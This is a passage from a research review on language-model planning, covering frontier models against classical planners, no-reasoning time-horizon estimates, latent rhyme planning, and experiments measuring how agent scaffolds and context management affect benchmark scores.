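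The token limit can't explain the whole collapse, because most models failed before nine disks, where a full answer takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this but argues that the models cut their answers short, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Several models succeeded when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

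The reply explains the failures on the larger River Crossing puzzles, which have no solution, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The Hanoi program is a standard programming exercise, so a model may remember it. Even so, an agent with a command line can write the program and run it. If a model knows the procedure but can't reliably type out a thousand moves, it needs help executing the procedure, not a scaffold that plans for it.

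### Frontier models against planning software

Later models have written much longer plans without tools. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. Classical planners had half an hour per problem on one processor core.

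| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 thus roughly equals LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms the strongest planner in the comparison. Renaming everything had drastically reduced GPT-4's success, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems after renaming. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld or Sokoban despite the new names, so some of its success may come from memory. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total.

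GPT-5 also wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions in the Miconic domain. Length alone therefore no longer prevents a model from writing a valid plan, at least when the plan has a regular structure.

The models worked without a scaffold or critic, so these results refute the claim that language models can't put actions in a workable order by themselves. There is still a case for checking the plans, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and without VAL a user could not safely tell which plans were bad. The models also use far more computing power than the classical planners.

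Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner and 44 in Childsnack, two domains where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30 and 23. Gemini solved fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu in Rovers (16 against 31) and Sokoban (15 against 22). In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom, a simple method that always works and requires no search. Sokoban is a better test of search because one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the models still trail Scorpion Maidu there.

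A team at Google DeepMind examined the quality of such plans. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, built Blocksworld problems in which each goal block starts in a separate tower. The length of the shortest plan is then

*C* = Σ 2*d*(*b*) + 2(*k* − 1),

where *d*(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b* and *k* is the number of goal blocks. If three goal blocks have two, three and no blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions.

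Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. When each tower held two goal blocks, the towers could no longer be cleared independently. Gemini still solved about 58% of these problems, as it had in the simpler version, but it found the shortest plan in only 10% of cases, down from 21%. Even 21% seems inconsistent with the claim by Bohnet and colleagues that the models follow the optimum with near-perfect precision. This suggests that Gemini has a good procedure for the simpler version but uses a wasteful one when the towers depend on each other.

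Speed comparisons with planning software depend heavily on the choice of problems. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 large Blocksworld problems, while Fast Downward solved only 13 within its 300-second limit. The researchers chose these problems to strain classical planners. On the small PlanBench problems, Fast Downward had solved every one almost instantly.

### The parts of planning that longer reasoning improves

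A total score also doesn't show which planning skills a model has. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. These included which actions are possible now, what state an action leads to, whether a goal can ever be reached, and which facts must become true on the way to it.

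They then compared statistical models of the answers. The best one gives the chance of a correct answer as a product,

*p* = *σ*(*θ*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>) × *σ*(*θ*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>),

where *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are two abilities of the language model, *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are the question's difficulty on each, and *σ* converts the difference into a probability. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. The first mostly concerns single actions and their effects, and it improved with model size and longer reasoning. The second concerns what is reachable at all, and it barely changed.

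Huang and colleagues also ran the models in OpenCode, where they could use files to record the states to explore, the states visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers. Eight models could work this way, and seven of them were no more accurate overall than with ordinary chain of thought. Having files to record a search evidently did not enable these models to carry one out. They are much smaller than the models that rival LAMA, however, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

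### Answers with no reasoning text

A model that answers without first writing out its reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT), has only the computation in its layers. Researchers test models on questions under this condition and express the result as a "no-CoT" time horizon. This horizon is not comparable with those of agents that have tools.

Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied METR's method to easy mathematics problems and had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate the human times. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, extended the approach to a large set of benchmarks, most of which require an answer of a single token. Its method fits a curve to the model's success on individual questions,

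*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*s*</sup>),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* is the steepness of the curve. Every benchmark has equal weight, and the fit corrects for lucky guesses and allows for errors in the human times. Resampling the benchmarks and questions thousands of times yields a range for *h*.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a range from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, *Think Fast* made a median forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

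In September 2026 the same team tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. They told the model to give its final answer as the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. They estimated its 50% horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. If the estimate is right, Astra reached the level forecast for the end of the decade about three months after the forecast was made.

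Astra's 80% horizon is only one or two minutes. In the main fit, *s* is about 0.55, so a task has to be about one-twelfth as long for Astra's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. The 80% horizon matters more for planning because an agent needs to get most of its steps right.

The gains were also very uneven.

| Task, answered without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon on the task |
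|---|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup (following a chain of references) | 63% | 100% | Too easy to estimate |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind coloured grids) | 28% | 92% | Too easy to estimate |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London (a puzzle with balls on pegs) | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
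| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (a number puzzle on a grid) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

The Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning, is probably the task here closest to Blocksworld. Astra nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score on it, yet Astra's horizon is only 17 seconds because the puzzles are short. Its horizon on competition mathematics is nearly a hundred times longer. The pooled figure of 15 to 40 minutes therefore greatly overstates how far ahead Astra can plan in such puzzles without writing anything down.

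### Ten imaginary benchmarks

The pooled figure is also uncertain because Astra did too well on much of the test, and estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and few of the others contain long tasks. With only the real short-answer tasks, the curve is too flat to give a precise horizon. The best fit is 2.5 hours, but resampling gives a median of 7.2 hours and no upper limit.

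The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with human times from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question in them. This lowered the best fit to 19 minutes. The estimate depends on how many benchmarks they add and how long the tasks are. Adding one at 32 hours gives a median of 1.6 hours, while adding twenty that start at one hour gives 13 minutes. If they instead remove the benchmarks that are too easy, the estimate is 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out Astra's best results.

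In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the assumed failures contradict the fitted curve and that no other evidence supports them. The reader wouldn't be surprised if Astra solved 60% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, or one somewhere above 8 minutes. The team replied that the curve is uninformative when the model gets nearly everything right. They also argued that Astra already does badly on short sudoku and KenKen puzzles, so it is reasonable to expect it to fail completely on some much longer ones. They accepted that the method is "not super principled".

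The objection is a good one, but it affects the top of the horizon's range much more than the bottom. On the short-answer tasks, the bottom stays between about 6 and 14 minutes whatever failures the team assumes, while the top varies from 28 minutes to no upper limit. Including the six benchmarks with longer answers raises the bottom to 13 minutes with the imaginary benchmarks and 35 without them. GPT-5.5's range is also wide, so the gains on individual tasks are stronger evidence of progress than a comparison of 3 minutes with 15 to 40 minutes.

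### How many steps fit into one answer

A separate test better shows what Astra can do in one pass. Subramani wrote new questions that require combining several facts in sequence, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. One question was which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra answered this correctly every time, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 30% of the time.

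Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade only as the capital furthest down the Danube. It fell to 62% when the question also replaced the Danube with "the longest river flowing through Ulm", and to 20% when it referred to Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps, compared with two or three for Sol. People who know the facts can answer in under two minutes, so a half-hour horizon doesn't mean that Astra can do in one pass any thinking that takes a person half an hour.

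The cause of the improvement is unclear. According to press reports, Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers more than once for each token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses its 22 layers twice and so performs 44 stages of processing. This kind of loop is inside the network and does not involve a scaffold. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra has one, and its chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but attributes most of its general performance to better training methods and data.

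Adding tokens that contain nothing about a problem can still improve a model's accuracy. When the team behind the Astra estimate added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem, accuracy rose by about 12 points from 77%. The gain presumably comes from the extra processing at those positions. They let the network do more computation in parallel, but they add no layers and, unlike a chain of thought, don't let the model write down an intermediate result.

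### A word chosen in advance

Test scores don't show whether a network represents a later part of its answer before it gets there. The best-known evidence that a network can do this comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), which traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". According to Anthropic, the researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme when it reached the end of the second line.

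Instead, they found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when they suppressed the features for that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) turns this into a definition, by which a model plans a word if it represents the word early and this representation influences the words leading up to it.

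Other researchers have since looked for this kind of planning in open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning for a rhyme into forward planning, in which the model forms the target, and backward planning, in which the target shapes the words before it. It finds signs of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds only forward planning in the Qwen-3 family. Activating the features of a new rhyme changed the last word in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the words before it did not make the new rhyme any more likely.

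Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more sceptical. In the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, they could read the coming rhyme from the network's state at the end of the first line, but altering that state changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models appeared to go back to the first line's rhyme word when producing the rhyme, which requires no plan. This supports the warning in *Before the Choice* (2026) that information about the future can be present in a network without influencing what it does.

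Models also left information unused when answering Huang and colleagues' planning questions. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states was 66% accurate at judging whether a proposed answer was valid, compared with 50% for the models themselves. So a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the network lacked the relevant information.

The rhyme experiments show that a language model can sometimes look beyond the next word, but the target in these experiments is only about seven words away. They don't test whether a model holds a plan of many actions, such as the order of steps in a software repair, before it writes any of the plan down.

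### What a single answer leaves out

All of these tests give the model everything it needs to know about the problem. A PDDL file lists in advance the available actions and what they do, so the model only has to put them in order. The auth.ts repair had no such file, and the model couldn't have planned its edit before the tests ran because it didn't yet know what was broken.

PDDL problems of this kind are also predictable, because every action has exactly the listed effect and nothing changes unless the planner changes it. A working agent may find that a command fails, a file is missing or someone else has edited the code. A high score on Blocksworld doesn't show whether a model would notice such problems and revise its plan.

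In another respect, planning in a single answer is harder than planning in a loop. One illegal move at step 50 invalidates the whole plan, whereas an agent in a loop would get an error message and could choose another move. A model that does poorly on these tests may therefore still do well with feedback, provided that it interprets the feedback correctly and doesn't get stuck repeating itself.

ARC-AGI-3 tests some of what is missing, because the model has to act in unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. Raschka reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra scored 99.9%, and according to OpenAI's announcement, it used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

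## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Researchers run the same model on the same tasks in different scaffolds to measure how much a scaffold adds once the model can act and see the results. Tests that allow the model only one answer can't measure this, though they do show how well it plans alone. The gaps between scaffolds range from undetectable to more than 40 percentage points. Most of the largest gaps come from comparisons in which one scaffold had less suitable tools or stopped when the context window was full. Extra control logic has helped some models and hurt others.

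### Large gaps on GAIA and SWE-bench

Starace ran one of the few comparisons with predictions registered in advance. Five models each had three attempts at 139 questions from the two easier levels of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffolds.

| Gap between best and worst scaffold, in points | Level 1 | Level 2 (harder) |
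|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, getting 56% of Level 2 right in the ReAct loop and 84% in the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater. These figures exclude runs that crashed because of a fault in the software connecting the scaffolds to Anthropic's models. If the crashes count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points. The fault occurred when a web page could not be fetched, and it mainly affected the two more structured scaffolds. Excluding the crashes may therefore remove some of the harder attempts from those two scaffolds' results while similar ones stay in ReAct's, so the 28-point gap may be too high.

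Starace had predicted smaller gaps for stronger models. Among the Anthropic models this was true on Level 1, but on Level 2 the strongest model had the largest gap.

It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from control logic, because the scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser but no text editor, while the other two had web search and a text editor. In Starace's statistical analysis, both structured scaffolds improved Opus's chances over ReAct by almost the same amount. They organise the work quite differently but share the same tools, so the tools may account for much of their advantage. Starace also ran the models with their reasoning modes off, which could make an outside planner more useful than usual.

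Comparing the two scaffolds with identical tools is a fairer test of control logic. On Level 2, Gemini scored 86% when one model call wrote a plan and another executed it, and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. Haiku scored only 23% on Level 1 with the plan written in advance, clearly below its results in the other two scaffolds. Control logic alone can evidently change a score by ten points or more, but a design that suits one model may work poorly for another.

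The other well-known large gaps come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a project that runs many agents on many benchmarks with the same testing software. It compared SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for repairing code, with a generalist scaffold used across several benchmarks. SWE-Agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small selection of real software issues. According to leaderboard figures quoted in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

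SWE-Agent has a command line built for editing code, whereas the generalist scaffold relies on general-purpose tools and prompts, so these gaps mostly reflect differences in execution support and instructions. A model that fixes 46% of issues with one set of tools and 12% with another is clearly able to plan repairs. Some of the gaps may also reflect technical failures. In three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

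### Comparisons with almost no gap

METR's test from February 2026 is the best-known evidence that changing the scaffold makes little difference. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the data (a bootstrap). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was usually ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin.

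METR suspected that 8 million tokens might be too few for Claude Code, but raising the budget to 32 million barely changed the result. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement from the companies' scaffolds. However, METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might have helped moderately, and Anthropic and OpenAI designed these products mainly for work with a person who checks in. The test is therefore good evidence that the products have no large advantage when an agent works alone, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

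Commonly used scaffolds produce similar results on programming benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 real software issues. One scaffold, Mini-SWE-Agent, gave the models only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. Two others, Pi and OpenCode, had no such limit and added tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Issues solved (in brackets, hard issues solved out of 51) | Mini-SWE-Agent | Pi | OpenCode |
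|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

The scaffold hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but that isn't the only reason for GLM-5.3's small gap, since it failed seven or eight of the hard issues in every scaffold. Inkling's results on the same issues ranged from 21 to 32.

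Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK on 50 command-line tasks. With the model held fixed, scores differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points. Only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it amounted to just four tasks. The scaffold did affect how the agents failed. With both models, failures in Goose were mostly reasoning errors, those in OpenHands involved poor verification or running out of turns, and those in OpenCode involved idling until time ran out.

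The gaps are small partly because most popular scaffolds share the same core loop, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) also points out. Comparing them mainly tests differences in tools, prompts and context handling, and can't show what would happen without a loop.

### What a share of variance measures

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in success and failure each factor explained. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The remaining 65% was mostly variation between runs. A scaffold that explains a small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the score.

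For results that are either success or failure, with an overall success rate *p*, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the scaffolds' average scores are *m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>*k*</sub>, the scaffold's share is

Var(*m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>*k*</sub>) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that agents solve 45% of tasks in one scaffold and 55% in another. Each success rate is 0.05 from the mean of 0.5, so the variance between scaffolds is 0.05², or 0.0025. The total variance is 0.25, so the scaffold explains just 1% of it, although switching to the better scaffold raises the score by ten percentage points. Most of the variance in any such experiment comes from some tasks succeeding and others failing within each scaffold.

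Zhang and colleagues (a different team from AutoScaffold's) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs each.

| Tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But by the formula above, the scaffold explains only about 0.7% of the variance in outcomes for these scores, and the model about 0.02%. Much of the apparent conflict between "0.3%" and "7.8 times" arises because the first figure is a share of the total variance in outcomes, while the second is a ratio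 to the variance between models.

Some of the disagreement is real, since on Zhang and colleagues' measure the variance between scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is only about a fifth of the variance between models. The choice of models and scaffolds explains this, so neither study's ratio holds for models and scaffolds in general. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, which keeps the differences between models small. They also designed their scaffolds to differ, and the minimal one could not shorten the context or retry after a failure. Dan and colleagues compared three usable products and included one model that was clearly weaker than the others.

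The models' ranking also changed in six of nine comparisons between pairs of scaffolds. But each cell had two runs of 100 tasks, so differences of a few points between models could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is more useful for showing how much each set of scaffold features adds. The improved scaffold has shorter context, simpler tool descriptions and automatic retries, which together raised scores by 3.5 to 7 points. The full scaffold adds control logic that has the agent check itself at every step, detects repeated actions and contradictions, validates outputs and can return to an earlier state. This raised scores by a further 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. These gains are some of the best evidence that control logic can help current models, although every agent was limited to 50 steps, and a longer limit might have let the simpler scaffolds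 catch up.

### When the context window fills up

A scaffold matters much more when the agent runs short of context. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested two configurations of one scaffold. In the control, the model received the whole conversation at every step, and the run ended when the conversation no longer fitted into the context window, even if the repair was unfinished. The treatment shortened old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the four newest results whole and cut the middle out of older ones, halving a result's maximum length each time its age doubled. The scaffold also prompted the model to change its approach when it repeated a failing command or kept reading without editing, and it corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands.

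The main experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model.

| Benchmark | Context window, in tokens | Tasks | Solved by control | Solved by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| FeatureBench | 47,104 | 183 | 2 | 3 |

The scaffold change more than doubled the number of tasks solved on SWE-bench Pro with the same model. On FeatureBench, few agents solved a whole task, but the average share of broken tests they repaired rose from 11% to 20%. The same settings also helped three other models on the SWE-bench Verified tasks. When Lewis treated tasks from the same repository as related, the gain in complete solutions remained statistically significant on SWE-bench Pro but not on SWE-bench Verified.

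With a window of 262,144 tokens, the gap on SWE-bench Verified was close to zero. This suggests that the shortening produced most of the benefit, because a model can repeat itself in a large window too, but Lewis didn't test the parts separately. The control also ends a long run, whereas current products compact the conversation and continue. The experiment therefore measures what happens without any context management. That is a failure of execution support, because a model with a good plan can still fail if the scaffold stops it before it makes the edit.

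Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, isolated the effect of context management more cleanly. They tested four open models with five ways of handling old text and four window sizes from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Context management helped most in small windows. Most of the benefit came from preventing overflow, which let the agents continue for longer but otherwise left their behaviour much as before. The most efficient method first removed old tool results and used a language model to summarise the history only if that wasn't enough. Saving the removed text for later retrieval didn't improve accuracy, because the models rarely retrieved it.

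Keeping more context can lower an agent's success rate. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary desktop programs and normally keeps the last three screenshots. On 93 tasks involving several programs, its success rate fell by 6.6 points when it kept only the latest screenshot and by 5.5 when it kept them all. Each setting was run once, so the difference between the two drops means little.

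Compaction can also hurt performance. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points but caused some weaker agents to get stuck in loops. Among agents that tended to stop too early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. A scaffold that rewrites the history can evidently make a weak model lose track of what it has already tried.

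### Adding and removing single parts

An ablation changes one part of a scaffold at a time. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to improve a scaffold over ten rounds, then tested the parts they had added. The scaffold began as a minimal loop with one tool, the command line. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. One agent analysed the failures, and another edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The system could undo edits that didn't work.

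The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues then put each new part into the original scaffold by itself.

| Part added | What it contained | Change in points | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Twelve lessons from earlier runs | +5.6 | Execution support |
| Tools | A command line that also shows hints from nearby files | +3.3 | Mostly execution support |
| Middleware (code between the model and its tools) | A forced check before the agent can finish | +2.2 | Control logic |
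| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | −2.3 | Instructions only |

These differences are small. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the middleware gained about two tasks and the prompt lost about two. The parts could well rank differently if the experiment were repeated.

The three useful parts gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, memory alone reached 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the complete scaffold. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts required much the same final check, so the agent spent its limited time repeating it.

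The agent also developed the scaffold on the same 89 tasks that Lin and colleagues used to test it. On SWE-bench Verified, which the agent had not seen, the complete scaffold scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%. Much of the 7.3-point gain therefore seems to come from knowledge about Terminal-Bench tasks stored in the scaffold for the model, rather than from a generally better way to control an agent.

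A second automatically improved scaffold also gained little from its prompts, and its gains came largely from stored knowledge and ready-made code. In *Harness^2* (2026), improvements to OpenCode raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average on office, web and programming tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the changes to the prompts lowered this average only to 79.3. Removing the skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work, lowered the score on web tasks by 6.9 points, and removing the scripts lowered the score on office tasks by 7.4.

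Fan and colleagues tested planning directly with a scaffold that asked the model to write a plan at the start, stored it, and showed it to the model again at every turn. Weaker models benefited because the plan kept them going long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models' accuracy hardly changed, but their runs became cheaper because they did fewer unnecessary checks after editing. Since the model wrote and updated the plan itself, the scaffold was closer to helping the model carry out a plan than to planning for it. The result is consistent with Anthropic's decision to stop giving its newer models a to-do list by default.

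Whether specialised tools helped also depended on the model. Models that were poor at using the command line did better with separate tools for reading, searching and editing, while those that were good at it did about as well with the command line alone, at much lower cost.

### Do stronger models depend less on their scaffolds?

If training teaches models to do what scaffolds used to do for them, the choice of scaffold should matter less for newer models. Published scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% in different scaffolds, a spread of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the scores ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%.

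The comparison exaggerates the change, because a model with a high score has fewer failures left for a scaffold to fix. The best scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30% fewer failures than the worst, and the best for the Opus models had 16% fewer. That decline is proportionally much smaller than the one from 20 points to 4.4. The second range also mixes two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. The first range may have the same problem, since Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 under the same name. Ranges also tend to widen as more scaffolds are compared.

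Experiments that run strong and weak models in the same scaffolds are more informative, and most of them suggest that scaffolding affects strong models less. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, only the weakest model's performance varied much between scaffolds. The planning feature in Fan and colleagues' study raised the success of weaker models but hardly affected stronger ones. Lin and colleagues' finished scaffold added 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only 2.3 for GPT-5.4 at two reasoning settings other than the one used in development. These results only partly fit the pattern, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the weakest of the four models but gained less than DeepSeek, and GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at the setting used in development.

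Starace's results are the main evidence against a general decline in dependence on scaffolding. Dependence may fall on tasks that have become easy for a model but not on tasks near the limit of its ability, which would explain these results. Opus 4.7's gap was 3 points on GAIA's easier questions and 28 on the harder ones. This explanation is tentative because the ReAct scaffold had different tools.

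Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will still need a good scaffold, and point out that commercial scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved. This added complexity is weak evidence about task performance, since companies add features for many reasons. Barbaste and colleagues note that the reported results for Mini-SWE-Agent, which has a hundred lines of code, are in the same range as those for systems a thousand times larger, although the figures come from different models and dates. They think the extra code in commercial products is mostly for things such as safety, recovery, cost control and extensibility.

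Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model has only the context the scaffold gives it, so it can't correct an error the scaffold hides. That is true of execution support, but it doesn't show that the scaffold has to decide when to check the work. In the auth.ts repair, the model decided that itself.

### Similar scores at very different costs

Scaffolds often differ more in token use than in accuracy. Vats and Golev found that one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in Mini-SWE-Agent, with nearly the same score. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in each of the three scaffolds, so the difference in token use depended on the model.

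More control logic doesn't necessarily increase resource use. On the harder GAIA questions, ReAct agents made 22 tool calls per attempt on average, compared with about 9 for the planner, actor and rater and 6 for the planner and executor. ReAct agents also produced more text and took longer. After a tool error, they reached a correct answer in 38% of runs, compared with 57% for the planner, actor and rater and 51% for the planner and executor. The systems used different tools, which may explain part of these differences.

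Some of the tokens an agent processes come from features it never uses. In *SHarP* (2026), a scaffold sent the model descriptions of 64 skills for a task that involved counting books in a PDF. Removing unneeded parts cut the first prompt from 19,706 to 12,953 tokens, with similar reductions at each later step. But removing the wrong part can increase token use. When the researchers removed the tool for submitting an answer, the agent could still work out the answer but had no normal way to end the run.

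Compaction can be expensive too. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, it multiplied the number of model calls by 1.7 to 3.1. Each rewrite of the context also prevented the provider from reusing its stored processing of the earlier prompt, and that reuse normally makes repeated text cheaper.

Failed runs are another large expense. Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, and that the failing agents had generally kept going rather than given up. A rule for ending hopeless runs early could therefore save a lot of money, though it would not improve the score and would risk ending some slow runs that would have succeeded.

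### Reporting the scaffold in benchmarks

These results make it risky to treat an agent's score as a property of the model. Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest of these scores, reached 55.4% in Claude Code. Comparing that figure with another model's score in the standard scaffold could make a difference between scaffolds look like a large difference between models. Such mismatches are common. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier tests on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of their models in the same scaffold.

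Benchmark organisers can require the same scaffold for every model. This makes a ranking easier to interpret, but it can favour models that suit the scaffold. In Kapoor and colleagues' web-browsing tests, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 likewise did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Testing in a fixed scaffold can also underestimate what a model could do in a better one, which matters if the aim is to find out whether the model is dangerous.

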